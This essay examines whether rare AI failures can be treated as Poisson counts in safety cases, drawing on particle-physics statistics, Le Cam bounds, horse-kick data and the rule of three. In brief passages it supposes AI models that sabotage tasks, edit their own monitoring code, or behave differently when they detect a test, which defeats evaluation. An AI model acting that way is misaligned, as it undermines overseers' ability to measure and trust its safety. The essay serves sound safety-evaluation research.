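# Whether Rare Catastrophic AI Failures Can Be Treated as Poisson Counts in Safety Cases

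## Barlow's claim and the safety argument built on it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced AI systems, says that safety cases were formally introduced in the United Kingdom and are now used in the car industry, healthcare, tall-building safety and AI. When the danger is a rare failure, some of the evidence may come from running the system many times, counting the failures, and inferring how often it will fail in use. This inference needs a probability model. For rare events, this is usually the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing any given number of events when they occur independently and with a fixed mean.

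Particle physicists rely heavily on this model and have good reasons to, but those reasons concern particles. Anyone who wants to apply it to an AI system that might sabotage one task in a million needs other reasons.

### What Barlow told the statisticians

In 2003 Roger Barlow, a particle physicist at Manchester University, gave a talk titled *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* at a PHYSTAT conference at SLAC, the accelerator laboratory in California. He had often explained statistics to physicists, but this time he had to explain physics to statisticians. According to Barlow's *PHYSTAT* (2006), the conference series began in 2000 as a workshop of physicists at CERN, and statisticians had joined by 2002.

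Barlow began his account of how particle physics uses statistics with the statement that "everything is a counting experiment". Physicists count events to measure a branching ratio, which is the fraction of a particle's decays that follow a given route, or a cross section, which expresses how readily a given process happens in a collision. Barlow also includes measurements of a particle's mass, even though mass can take any value on a continuous scale. For each decay, experimenters combine the energies and momenta of the products into a single number and enter it in a histogram. For the B⁰ meson, the entries cluster around 5.28 GeV/c², with a standard deviation of 0.0025. Experimenters get the mass by fitting a curve to the histogram, and the number of entries in each bin is a Poisson count.

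Barlow immediately admits exceptions in the detailed reconstruction of what each particle did, so his "everything" means most of one field. He also tells the statisticians that other fields will need other tools. Physicists also use "counting experiment" in a narrower sense. *Signal Significance in Particle Physics* uses it for a search in which physicists define a class of events by fixed criteria, count them, estimate how many would have occurred anyway, and calculate how surprising the total is under the explicit assumption that it follows a Poisson distribution.

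Barlow's first reason why the assumption serves physicists so well is that the randomness comes from quantum mechanics. A single decay is unpredictable, and no further knowledge of the particle would help. For example, a short-lived neutral kaon decays into two charged pions with probability 69% and into two neutral ones with probability 31%, even when the kaons are prepared in exactly the same way. Barlow distinguishes this randomness from sampling error, measurement error and effects that the experimenter forgot to consider. Particles also do not age, so the chance that one decays in the next instant is the same however long it has existed.

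His other reasons have more to do with what the experimenters know. Barlow says physicists almost always control and understand their uncertainties, and they know that a count of N has a standard deviation of √N. They also know the mathematical form of the signal and background distributions, except for a few parameters that they fit to the data. And they have little use for the idea of a parent population, the larger group that a statistician normally imagines a sample comes from, as a pollster's respondents come from an electorate, because the randomness lies in the particles and would be there without any sampling. If there is a parent population at all, Barlow says, it is the infinite set of events that the experiment might have recorded.

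Barlow then lists the standard methods that his colleagues rarely use. Student's t-test is for small samples whose spread is unknown, analysis of variance is for problems with unknown variances, and the design of experiments is largely a way to limit effects that nobody can control. Physicists also neglect time series and non-parametric statistics, the latter being for data whose distribution has no known form. This list is probably the most useful part of the talk for people who test AI systems, because each method addresses a difficulty that Barlow's field mostly lacks. Anyone who uses the physicists' Poisson counts without these methods needs grounds for thinking that AI testing also lacks those difficulties.

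Even in physics, the "almost always" was open to some doubt. Experiments in the 1950s and 1960s had statistical errors of around 10%. By 2003 the largest experiments had reduced these to about 0.1%, small enough to reveal errors in calibration and other systematic effects. Poisson statistics still accounted well for the statistical part of the uncertainty, but Barlow's 2006 article describes many areas as dominated by systematic effects, which physicists understood much less well.

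### Trials, failures and the Poisson formula

A *trial* is one opportunity for a failure, such as one response from a model or one task completed by an agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps. A *failure* is one occurrence of the dangerous behaviour that testers are looking for. *Exposure* is the number of trials, or the amount of use, over which testers count failures, and the *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per trial or other stated unit of exposure. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) also uses "failure" broadly, for crashes and other events of interest on the road. It uses "failure rate" for both the parameter of a Poisson process and the probability of a failure in one mile, which are nearly equal when failures are rare.

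If the expected number of failures over the whole test is λ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly r of them:

P(r) = λ^r · e^(−λ) / r!

Barlow (2019), in *Practical statistics for particle physics*, derives the Poisson distribution as a limit of the binomial and shows that the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. The binomial describes the number of failures in a fixed number of independent trials, each with the same probability of failure. It approaches the Poisson as the number of trials becomes very large and the probability very small while their product stays fixed at λ.

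Suppose that a model fails once in 5,000 responses on average and that testers collect 10,000 independent responses. The expected number of failures, λ, is then 2. The Poisson probability of no failures is e^(−2), or 13.5%, and the exact binomial calculation also gives 13.5%. One failure and two failures each have a Poisson probability of 27.1%, and five or more have a probability of about 5%. So roughly one such test in seven would show no failures even though the model fails at the stated rate.

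If the model is instead deterministic, it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Say it fails on one prompt in 5,000, and a careless tester picks a single prompt at random and runs it 10,000 times. The expected number of failures is still 2 and the result is still a count, but it can only be 0 or 10,000. Its variance is close to 20,000, and the chance of a clean test is 99.98%. Whether counts are Poisson depends on how the failures came about, so it does not follow from the fact that the tester recorded counts.

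Physicists, too, sometimes treat a binomial count as Poisson. In his lectures, Barlow describes an experiment in which a detector identifies 900 of 1,000 positrons, an efficiency of 90%. One colleague takes the error as √900, which gives an uncertainty of 3 percentage points. Another uses the 100 positrons the detector missed and takes √100, which gives 1 point. Both are wrong because the total was fixed at 1,000, which makes the count binomial. The correct uncertainty is 0.9 points. Barlow says he has seen this mistake in practice more than once.

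### The argument in five premises

Barlow does not discuss AI safety. He mentions neural networks in his talk only as a tool for sorting events. The argument below is a reconstruction of what someone would have to believe to use his way of counting in a safety case, and no author discussed here makes all of it.

1. Failures arrive independently of one another and at a fixed mean rate.
2. A small count of failures, or a count of zero, puts an upper limit on that rate.
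3. Testers can recognise real failures and tell them from false alarms.
4. The number of failures measures the danger.
5. The rate found in testing carries over to deployment.

If all five premises hold and the limit is low enough, the system is acceptably safe to deploy. Premise 2 follows mathematically from premise 1. Barlow cites the standard result that an experiment with no events can exclude, at 95% confidence, an expected number of 3 or more. Premise 3 is a practical matter in physics too, and he warns that every selection of events loses some real ones and includes some false ones. He is also unsure what limit to state when the expected background is large and nothing is observed.

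Barlow does not defend premises 4 and 5, and in his field they hardly need defending. A physicist measuring a branching ratio wants to know the count itself, and no kaon decay is worse than another. Kaons in next year's experiment will also decay with the same probabilities as kaons in this year's. The argument about AI therefore has to justify both premises, which physicists never had to do.

The closest published argument comes from railway engineering. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, start from the practice of setting a highest tolerable rate of dangerous random failures for each safety function. They propose counting a machine-learning component's errors toward that rate, since the component is basically a statistical model and will be wrong with some probability. They also consider whether a record of failure-free operation could replace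 an analysis of the model. They cite a requirement of 3 million failure-free hours at the lowest safety grade and 300 million at the highest, which they say is hard to reach in practice. Their approach comes close to premises 1 and 2. But they do not accept premise 4 in its simple form, because they think classification errors must be weighted by importance, not just counted. They also make premise 5 conditional on the training data resembling the operating conditions.

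### Where the randomness would come from

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, rejects the approach because she disputes premise 1. Hardware parts fail at random, for instance when radiation upsets a component, and engineers can measure how often this happens, whereas software fails systematically. Her example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same moment. This is a design fault, and it remains until somebody changes the design. She argues that methods that assume random failure do not suit AI systems and will not uncover the design problems behind their failures.

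She seems to be right on the second point, since a failure rate does not show what to repair. On the first, the contrast with Barlow is less complete than it looks, because a fault can be a permanent part of the design and still be triggered at random. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) sets out two conditions for treating software failures as a Poisson process. An outside influence that can be regarded as random must trigger the errors, and the triggering must be stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a learned image classifier that has to detect a sign. The classifier is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer for a given image, but the analysis treats its errors as equivalent to random failures because the images arrive at random from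 the space of possible inputs.

Barlow says that the Poisson distributions of particle physics are just like those of any conventional Poisson process, so quantum mechanics is only one of the possible sources of them. It gives physicists randomness that does not depend on how anyone chose the sample. With a deterministic AI model, all the randomness comes from the choice of inputs, and with a model that samples its answers, much of it still does. The parent population of inputs, which Barlow could set aside, therefore determines the failure rate.

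His remark about ageing has a closer counterpart in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord (2025) applied the model of radioactive decay to the tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, on which the evaluation group METR tests AI agents. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human, however far it has already got. Each agent would then have a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The model predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as its half-life. METR had estimated 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, and Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error.

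Ord gave up the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the hazard (the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next moment) falls over the course of a task for every model tested. That conclusion is now in doubt as well. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the same curve of success against task length can arise when each task has its own constant hazard and some tasks are harder than others. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations, but in METR's data Zhao finds no model for which such runs clearly show a falling hazard. For five leading models in an earlier release of the data, such runs point to a rising hazard, though only under assumptions the data cannot verify. In a later release, the answer depends on how METR obtained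 the human times.

The dispute has limited bearing on counting because it concerns ordinary failures and how the hazard changes within a task. If each completed task is one trial, testers can count failed tasks without knowing whether the hazard rose or fell during the task. But they need that information if they measure exposure in hours of agent work and want to treat a hundred short tasks as equal to one long one.

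The assumption of a fixed rate can fail for a simpler reason. An AI system can change during testing, whereas the properties of kaons stay the same throughout an experiment. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* describes independent trials with a constant probability of failure as a fair approximation in many practical settings, but says the model is likely to break down when developers alter the learned components during the test.

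### From the count to the danger

Some AI evaluators already use parts of the argument. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) sets out a "naïve safety case" to question it. The case assumes that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, misbehaves on each input with a fixed probability, such as 1%, independently of the other inputs. After enough tests without misbehaviour, the probability that the model is misaligned falls from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the probability being fixed and the misbehaviour being independent across inputs.

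*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), for example, makes its assumption for premise 3 explicit. The method searches a large sample of conversations for new types of misaligned behaviour and uses the binomial distribution to calculate how common a type could be and still appear fewer than ten times. It then assumes that the review procedure catches every type that appears ten times or more, which the binomial calculation does not test.

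The failure count also depends on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The strictest includes only harmful outputs, the next adds other cases in which the model did not refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its outputs, while Gemma produced almost none but had a non-refusal rate of 14.14%. Over a million queries, the broadest definition would add about 61,000 failures to GPT-OSS's total, all of which might be harmless.

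In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) model the number of catastrophes separately from the harm each one causes. They borrow the compound Poisson process from insurance, in which catastrophes arrive at a constant rate, each causes a loss of random size, and the losses are added up. They call the model simplistic and use it to estimate risk, not as part of a safety case. A Poisson count covers only the number of catastrophes. Modeling the size of the losses requires some idea of what could go wrong, which Carpenter and colleagues regard as the main thing missing for advanced AI.

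The last premise uses a failure rate measured in testing to forecast failures in real use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* multiplies the measured failure probability by the expected number of queries. At one failure in 5,000 responses, a million queries would produce 200 failures. The accuracy of this forecast depends on how closely the test prompts match the real ones. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how much a mismatch can affect the result, using the example of a program that tells dogs from cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will find an error rate of 6% on average, while one who tests the same program with the proportions reversed will find 14%. Germany has about three dogs to every four cats, which gives an error rate of 9.3%.

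Wiesbrock proposes modelling the conditions of use and drawing test cases in the same proportions. This works for an image classifier, which treats a picture the same way wherever it comes from. It would not be enough for a model that can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in the two. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* raises this possibility as an objection to its own naïve case.

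## When counts of rare failures follow a Poisson distribution

Premise 1 is that failures occur independently and at a fixed mean rate. Failure counts can still follow a Poisson distribution when some trials are riskier than others and the failures are of different kinds.

### From many small chances to one formula

The standard derivation starts from the binomial distribution, and Border (2021), in *The Law of Small Numbers*, goes through it step by step. Suppose that a test has n independent trials and that each fails with probability λ/n, so the expected number of failures is λ however many trials there are. The binomial probability of exactly r failures is

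P(r) = [n(n − 1) ··· (n − r + 1) / r!] · (λ/n)^r · (1 − λ/n)^(n − r)

The same expression in a different order is

P(r) = (λ^r / r!) · [1 · (1 − 1/n) ··· (1 − (r − 1)/n)] · (1 − λ/n)^(−r) · (1 − λ/n)^n

Now let n grow while r and λ stay the same. Everything in the square brackets approaches 1, and so does (1 − λ/n)^(−r). The last factor, the probability that every trial passes, approaches e^(−λ). That leaves λ^r · e^(−λ) / r!, the Poisson formula. The number of trials and the probability of failure per trial now appear only as their product, λ. Ten thousand trials with a failure rate of one in 5,000 therefore give almost the same distribution as a million trials with a rate of one in 500,000.

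### Trials with unequal chances

In this derivation, every trial has the same probability of failure, which is unrealistic for an AI system. A request for a pasta recipe is presumably less likely to lead to sabotage than a request to edit the code that monitors the model. Suppose instead that trial i fails with probability p_i, and let λ be the sum of the p_i. Last and Penrose, in *Lectures on the Poisson Process*, prove that the count still approaches a Poisson distribution with mean λ, provided that the largest p_i shrinks towards zero as the number of trials grows.

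A tester with a finite number of trials also wants to know how large the error is. Le Cam (1960), in *An Approximation Theorem for the Poisson Binomial Distribution*, supplied a bound, which Sason (2012), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective of the Poisson Approximation via the Chen-Stein Method*, gives in its usual modern form:

total variation distance ≤ Σ p_i²

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. If the distance between the Poisson distribution and the true distribution of the failure count is 0.01, then the Poisson probability of any set of counts, such as no failures or three or more, is wrong by at most one percentage point.

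A test might consist of 10,000 independent trials, half with a failure probability of 0.00001 and half with a probability 19 times as high, 0.00019. The expected number of failures is 0.05 + 0.95 = 1. The squared probabilities sum to 0.0000005 + 0.0001805 = 0.000181, so the distance from a Poisson distribution with mean 1 is below 0.0002. The exact probability of no failures is 36.785%, and the Poisson formula gives 36.788%. The difference between the two halves of the test has practically no effect on the distribution of the count.

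*Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) gives a short proof that goes back to Serfling in 1975. It pairs each trial, which produces 0 or 1 failures, with a Poisson variable whose mean is the trial's failure probability p_i, and arranges the pair to agree as often as possible. They then disagree with probability p_i(1 − e^(−p_i)), which is at most p_i². The Poisson variables are independent, so their sum has exactly the Poisson distribution that the tester wants to use. The two totals can differ only if at least one pair disagrees, which has probability at most Σ p_i².

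Le Cam's inequality becomes useless for very large tests. With 100 million trials in the same mixture, the expected number of failures is 10,000 and the bound is 1.81, although the distance can never exceed 1. Sason also cites a sharper bound by Barbour and Hall, who multiplied Σ p_i² by (1 − e^(−λ))/λ, which brings the bound back down to 0.000181. They also proved that the true distance is never less than 1/32 of their bound, so the bound can be improved by at most a factor of 32. For a large test, the accuracy of the Poisson approximation therefore depends on Σ p_i² divided by λ. This ratio is the average failure probability, with each trial weighted by its own failure probability, and it stays the same when the test is made longer with the same mixture of trials.

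The approximation gets worse when a few trials with high probabilities account for most of the expected failures. Suppose that ten prompts each fail with probability 10% and the other 9,990 never fail. The mean is again 1, but Σ p_i² is 0.1, and the exact probability of a test with no failures is 34.9%, compared with 36.8% under the Poisson approximation. If a single prompt is certain to fail and the others never do, the count is always 1. Le Cam points out that some probabilities can be close to 1/4 without harming the approximation, as long as they contribute little to the mean.

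When trials are independent, the variance of the count is λ − Σ p_i², so it never exceeds the Poisson value of λ. And since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the true probability of a clean test is never more than e^(−λ). So even where the Poisson approximation is poor, a tester who uses it to interpret a clean test will, if anything, overestimate the chance that a dangerous system would pass.

### Adding sources and sorting failures

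Failures may also have different causes. Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes files it should have kept. In a given test, it is expected to do so 0.7 times because it misreads a path and 0.3 times because a tool returns a wrong list of files. If the two counts are Poisson and independent, their total is Poisson with mean 1. Mathematicians call this superposition.

The separate sources do not have to be Poisson for their total to be approximately Poisson. The limit theorem in Last and Penrose covers sources that can each produce several failures, provided that each is unlikely to produce any and that the combined chance of some source producing two or more is negligible. For example, a hundred obscure bugs, each with a 1% chance of appearing once, give nearly the same distribution of failures as one bug with a Poisson count whose expected value is 1. One of their exercises is to construct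 two Poisson counts that depend on each other and still have a Poisson total, so a total that fits the Poisson formula does not prove that its sources are independent.

Marking works in the opposite direction, from the total to its parts. Suppose the number of failures is Poisson with mean 20, and each failure has a 5% chance of being severe, regardless of the others. Then the number of severe failures is Poisson with mean 1, the number of minor ones is Poisson with mean 19, and the two counts are independent. If both rates are known, finding 30 minor failures in a test is no reason to expect more or fewer severe ones. The counts would not be independent if the total were fixed. In Barlow's positron example the total was 1,000, so every positron the detector identified meant one fewer that it missed.

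Failures can differ from one another and still have Poisson counts. Particle physicists routinely rely on this. In Barlow's mass histogram, events in different bins differ in measured mass, yet each bin holds a Poisson count. *Introduction to Statistical Data Analysis in Particle Physics* (2026), notes for a Sino-Thai summer school, requires a fixed expected number of events and independence between them, much as premise 1 does, and neither condition requires the events to be alike.

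A total count can be close to Poisson even when the rate varies over time, so the notes are too strict in saying that such variation breaks the first condition. Suppose that developers replace the model halfway through a test, on a date they chose in advance. The p_i change on that date, but Le Cam's inequality allows them to differ, and the total is still close to Poisson. However, its mean reflects both models, so it is of little use to a customer who will get only the second. If the developers replace the model because of the failures they have seen, the later probabilities depend on the earlier results and the trials are no longer independent. An unknown condition that raises or lowers the risk in all trials at once is a more serious problem for the approximation, because it makes the mean itself random.

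### How much dependence a count tolerates

Independence does not have to be perfect either. Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon (1989), in *Two Moments Suffice for Poisson Approximations*, present a method due to Chen for counting events that depend on one another. For each trial, the user lists a neighbourhood, meaning the trial itself and any others that it may depend on. If each trial is fully independent of everything outside its neighbourhood, the version of the bound in Sason reduces to

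total variation distance ≤ (b₁ + b₂) · (1 − e^(−λ))/λ

The term b₁ is the sum, over every trial and every member of its neighbourhood, of the product of their failure probabilities. The term b₂ is the sum, over every trial and every other member of its neighbourhood, of the probability that both fail.

Suppose that testers run 10,000 agent tasks, two on each virtual machine, and that each task fails with probability 0.0001, so the expected number of failures is 1. Suppose also that if one task on a machine fails, the other has a 1% chance of failing, a hundred times the usual rate. Then b₁ is 0.0002, b₂ is 0.01, and the distance from the Poisson distribution is at most 0.0064. Even with this fairly strong dependence between tasks on the same machine, probabilities calculated from the Poisson distribution are off by at most about two-thirds of a percentage point.

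If the second task always fails when the first does, b₂ rises to 1 and the bound rises to 0.63, which is too large to be useful. The count is far from Poisson in that case because failures always come in pairs. A total of exactly one failure is impossible, but the Poisson formula gives it a probability of 36.8%. Testers therefore need to show that one failure seldom brings others with it, but not that their trials have nothing in common.

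### Where the randomness comes from in AI testing

Kaon decay is inherently random. In a test of an AI system, randomness can come from the sampling of the model's output, the choice of prompts and the model's environment, but some tests lack one or more of these sources.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to harmless output on one run and dangerous output on another. A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the probability that it produces the dangerous behaviour when the model is sampled once. If testers run a fixed list of 10,000 prompts once each, with separate random choices for each run, the elicitation probabilities are the p_i in Le Cam's inequality. The number of runs that produce the behaviour is close to Poisson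 if these probabilities are small. Its mean is the sum of the probabilities for that list, and does not measure how the model would respond to other prompts.

Testers can instead draw each prompt at random from a large collection, such as a log of real conversations. Before the draw, every trial then has the same probability of failure, which is the average elicitation probability across the whole collection. If the draws are independent, the number of failures is binomial however much the prompts differ, and it is close to Poisson if the average probability is small.

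Barlow makes a similar point about probability when he teaches physicists. Probability is usually defined as the long-run fraction of trials in which something happens, so it depends on both the event and the group of cases chosen for counting. His example is a friend, Hans, who turns 40 today. German life insurers pay out on 0.4% of their 40-year-old male clients, which gives Hans a 99.6% chance of reaching 41. But Hans neither smokes nor drinks, so perhaps the figure is 99.8%, and he owns a Harley-Davidson, so perhaps it is 99.0%. Barlow accepts all three numbers. He suggests, in what he admits is an unorthodox view, that a muon's lifetime might be different and belong to the muon alone. An AI model's failure rate is like Hans's chances, so a safety case that gives a rate without naming the collection of prompts it applies to is incomplete.

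The choice of prompts matters even more under deterministic decoding, where the software always picks the most probable token. If the computer reproduces its arithmetic exactly, every p_i on a fixed list of prompts is 0 or 1, so the failure count is not random. Le Cam's inequality gives no useful bound here, because Σ p_i² equals the number of failures.

When testers draw each prompt independently at random, the failure count again follows a distribution close to Poisson. If the careless tester in the earlier example had drawn all 10,000 prompts separately, the distance from the Poisson distribution would have been at most 10,000 × (1/5,000)², or 0.0004. The spread of this distribution describes how the count would vary across the lists of prompts that the testers might have drawn. These possible lists correspond to Barlow's infinite set of events that an experiment might have recorded.

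The sample size is the number of independent draws, not the number of runs. A tester who draws ten prompts and writes a thousand paraphrases of each may learn little more about a deterministic model than the original ten would have shown. If specialists write prompts by hand to provoke failures, the prompts are not randomly drawn at all. This can be a very good way to find failures, but with deterministic decoding the number found has no Poisson distribution from which to infer a rate.

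The environment matters most for agents, which interact with web pages, other users, and tools that sometimes time out. These interactions can make even a deterministic model behave differently on the same task. But testers have less control over the environment than over the prompts, and many trials may share it. If a website goes down for an afternoon, the outage affects every task that needs the site. The environment may therefore add randomness while making trials less independent.

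### Horse kicks and quantum mechanics

None of this randomness has to be quantum. Even the random choice of tokens usually comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number into a sequence that looks random. Every choice is predictable to anyone who knows the starting number, unlike the decay of one of Barlow's kaons.

Data on deaths in the Prussian army help to show whether the difference matters. In 1898 the statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz published the number of soldiers killed by horse kicks in 14 army corps over the 20 years from 1875 to 1894. There were 196 deaths in 280 corps-years (one corps observed for one year), or 0.70 per corps-year. These figures are from Border, who recalculated the Poisson predictions. Bortkiewicz also gave separate figures for ten of the corps, which *Bortkiewicz on horse-kicks* reproduces from the original.

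| Deaths in a corps-year | 14 corps: observed | 14 corps: Poisson | 10 corps: observed | 10 corps: Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144 | 139.0 | 109 | 108.7 |
| 1 | 91 | 97.3 | 65 | 66.8 |
| 2 | 32 | 34.1 | 22 | 20.2 |
| 3 | 11 | 7.9 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Each death had an ordinary cause, such as a startled horse with a man standing behind it, and a well-informed observer might have foreseen some of them. The counts are still close to Poisson. Border measures the fit with a p-value, the probability that a true Poisson process would fit at least as badly. He gets 0.80 for the 14 corps, 0.95 for the flying bombs that hit 576 small sectors of south London in the Second World War, and 0.23 for the alpha particles that Rutherford and Geiger counted in 1910. None of these values is evidence against the Poisson distribution, and the alpha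 particles, the only quantum process of the three, do not fit it any better than the others.

The ten corps fit a Poisson distribution more closely than all 14 because the other four had a higher death rate. According to *Death by Horse Kicks*, an R Documentation page on the data, those four were organised differently, and the statistician R. A. Fisher left them out in 1925. Subtracting the figures for the ten corps from those for all 14 gives 74 deaths in 80 corps-years for the four, or 0.93 per corps-year, against 0.61 in the ten. Combining the two groups raises the variance above the mean, to 0.76 against 0.70, whereas both are 0.61 in the ten corps alone.

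This is consistent with Le Cam's inequality. The table compares 280 separate counts with a common mean, so it is sensitive to differences between corps. The total of 196 deaths is one count that follows a Poisson distribution even if some corps had more dangerous horses, as long as the deaths were independent and each corps's rate was fixed.

Rare events do not have to follow the Poisson distribution, although Bortkiewicz's name for his finding, the law of small numbers, suggests that they do. Sheynin (2008) argues in *Bortkiewicz' Alleged Discovery* that the law was only a principle, with no mathematical expression, and agrees with the mathematician Kolmogorov, who had denied its worth. The horse-kick data show that counts can follow a Poisson distribution without quantum mechanics, but they do not show that rare failures of another system will.

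Physicists know before an experiment begins that radioactive decays are independent, because quantum mechanics implies it. Bortkiewicz had no such theory for deaths from horse kicks, but he had 196 deaths with which to check the pattern. AI testers who find two failures, or none, have no such theory and too few failures to tell whether they came from a Poisson process. They have to justify using the Poisson formula by how they designed and ran the test.

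### A checklist for testers

1. Each trial should have a small probability of failure. Testers seldom know the individual probabilities, but they can rerun any prompt that fails. If it fails again and again, a few such prompts may account for most of the expected failures, and the Poisson formula may be a poor approximation.

2. The trials should be independent, or nearly so. This calls for a separate draw for each prompt, fresh random choices for each run, a clean environment for each task and no memory that carries over from one task to the next.

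3. The total mean should be fixed. Nobody should change the model, its instructions or the mix of prompts in response to the results, and no unknown condition should make the whole test riskier or safer.

4. Testers should settle the sampling plan before they look at any results, including the source of the prompts, the number of trials, the definition of a failure and the rule for stopping. If a developer may run a test with an expected count of 2 up to five times and report only the best result, the chance of a clean report rises from 13.5% to 52%. A tester who instead keeps going until the third failure has fixed the count at 3 and left only the number of trials to chance, so the count is not Poisson at all.

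## Upper limits from few or no observed failures

Premise 2, that a count of few or no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, follows from the Poisson formula in one line. But the limit is usually much too high to show that a widely used system will never cause a catastrophe.

### The rule of three

The probability of a test with no failures, e^(−λ), falls as λ rises, and it reaches 5% when

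e^(−λ) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996

If λ, the expected number of failures in a test, were 3.0 or more, the test would have shown a failure at least 95% of the time. Testers who see none can therefore exclude such values at 95% confidence. Since λ is the failure rate multiplied by the number of trials, n, the upper limit on the rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Statistics for Particle Physics* (Barlow, 2022) recommends such limits to physicists because most searches for new effects are unsuccessful, and a limit is more informative than a report that nothing was seen.

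Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026), in *ANI-Gamut*, use the rule of three to plan tests of AI agents that reconfigure computer networks. They worry most about damage to services that were already running, and they put the standard for real networks at a probability of about one in 100,000. They note that showing a probability below 1% takes a few hundred runs without a failure. By the same rule, showing one below one in 100,000 would take 300,000. In their pilot no agent damaged an existing service, but the largest group had only 20 runs, for which the rule gives an upper limit of 15%. The exact binomial limit is 13.9%, and the difference shrinks quickly as the number of runs grows.

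When testers see failures, they solve for the λ at which seeing that many or fewer has a probability of 5%. For one failure the equation is e^(−λ) · (1 + λ) = 0.05, and each further failure adds another Poisson term to the left side.

| Failures observed | 95% upper limit on λ | Limit on the rate after 100,000 trials | Trials needed for a limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.0 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
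| 1 | 4.74 | 4.7 in 100,000 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6.3 in 100,000 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7.8 in 100,000 | 775,000 |

These limits assume that the trials are independent and that the testers chose the number of trials in advance. Correlated trials count as fewer independent ones. A tester might plan 300,000 trials, see one failure, and extend the test to 474,000 in the hope of seeing no more. This gives the system two chances to pass, so a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

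### What 95% confidence means

The 95% confidence level describes the method that produced the limit, not the probability that the failure rate is below 3/n. Barlow defines a statement made with 95% confidence as one from a collection of statements, each either true or false, of which at least 95% are true.

The difference can be large when most systems are bad. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 models and states a 95% upper limit on λ for each. Ten of the models never fail, and the other 990 have an expected count of 5 failures per test. About 7 of the 990 will show no failures by luck, so about 17 models will have clean tests. The laboratory states that λ is below 3.0 for all 17, but about 7 of these statements are false, so a customer who chooses one of the 17 has about a 40% chance of getting a dangerous model. The method still works as it should over the whole collection, since about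 960 of the 1,000 statements are true.

To give the probability that a particular model's failure rate is below the limit, a tester needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test, and combines it with the test results using Bayes' theorem. Barlow notes that a flat prior, which treats all values of λ as equally likely, gives the same upper limits as the table above. He calls this a coincidence, and it does not hold for lower limits. A flat prior is also not neutral, because it makes a λ between 0 and 3 no more likely than one between 1,000 and 1,003, which few people would believe about a model being considered for release.

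### From the test to a billion uses

A model that passes 100,000 trials without a failure may go into a product that people use a billion times. At the upper limit of 3 in 100,000, the expected number of failures in those uses is 30,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate that high.

If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the important quantity is the probability of at least one failure, 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is now the expected number of failures in deployment. When λ is small, this probability is almost equal to λ. The next table shows how many trials without a failure are needed to bring the 95% upper limit on λ down to various values.

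| Expected failures in a billion uses | Probability of at least one | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 1 billion |
| 1 | 63% | 3 billion |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 30 billion |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 300 billion |

For the expected number of failures to be below 0.01, the failure rate must be below 1 in 100 billion. Under the rule of three, showing this requires 300 billion trials without a failure. At a thousand trials a second, the test would take nine and a half years, and it would be 300 times as large as the deployment.

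Testers cannot reach the required number of trials by counting every step of a long task as a trial, because an upper limit on the failure rate per step is not an upper limit on the failure rate per task. They could try to extrapolate from the riskiest prompts, but they would then be relying on an assumption about how risk varies between prompts in place of the missing trials.

### The infeasibility arguments of 1993

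Engineers had already met this problem in aircraft software. The most commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) objected that nobody could show that software met this requirement, though they did not think it excessive. A system that met it would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and it would be one of many systems on board.

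They treated failures as a Poisson process and began with a flat prior on the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing. By the same formula, the AI model with 100,000 clean trials has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through a billion uses without a failure.

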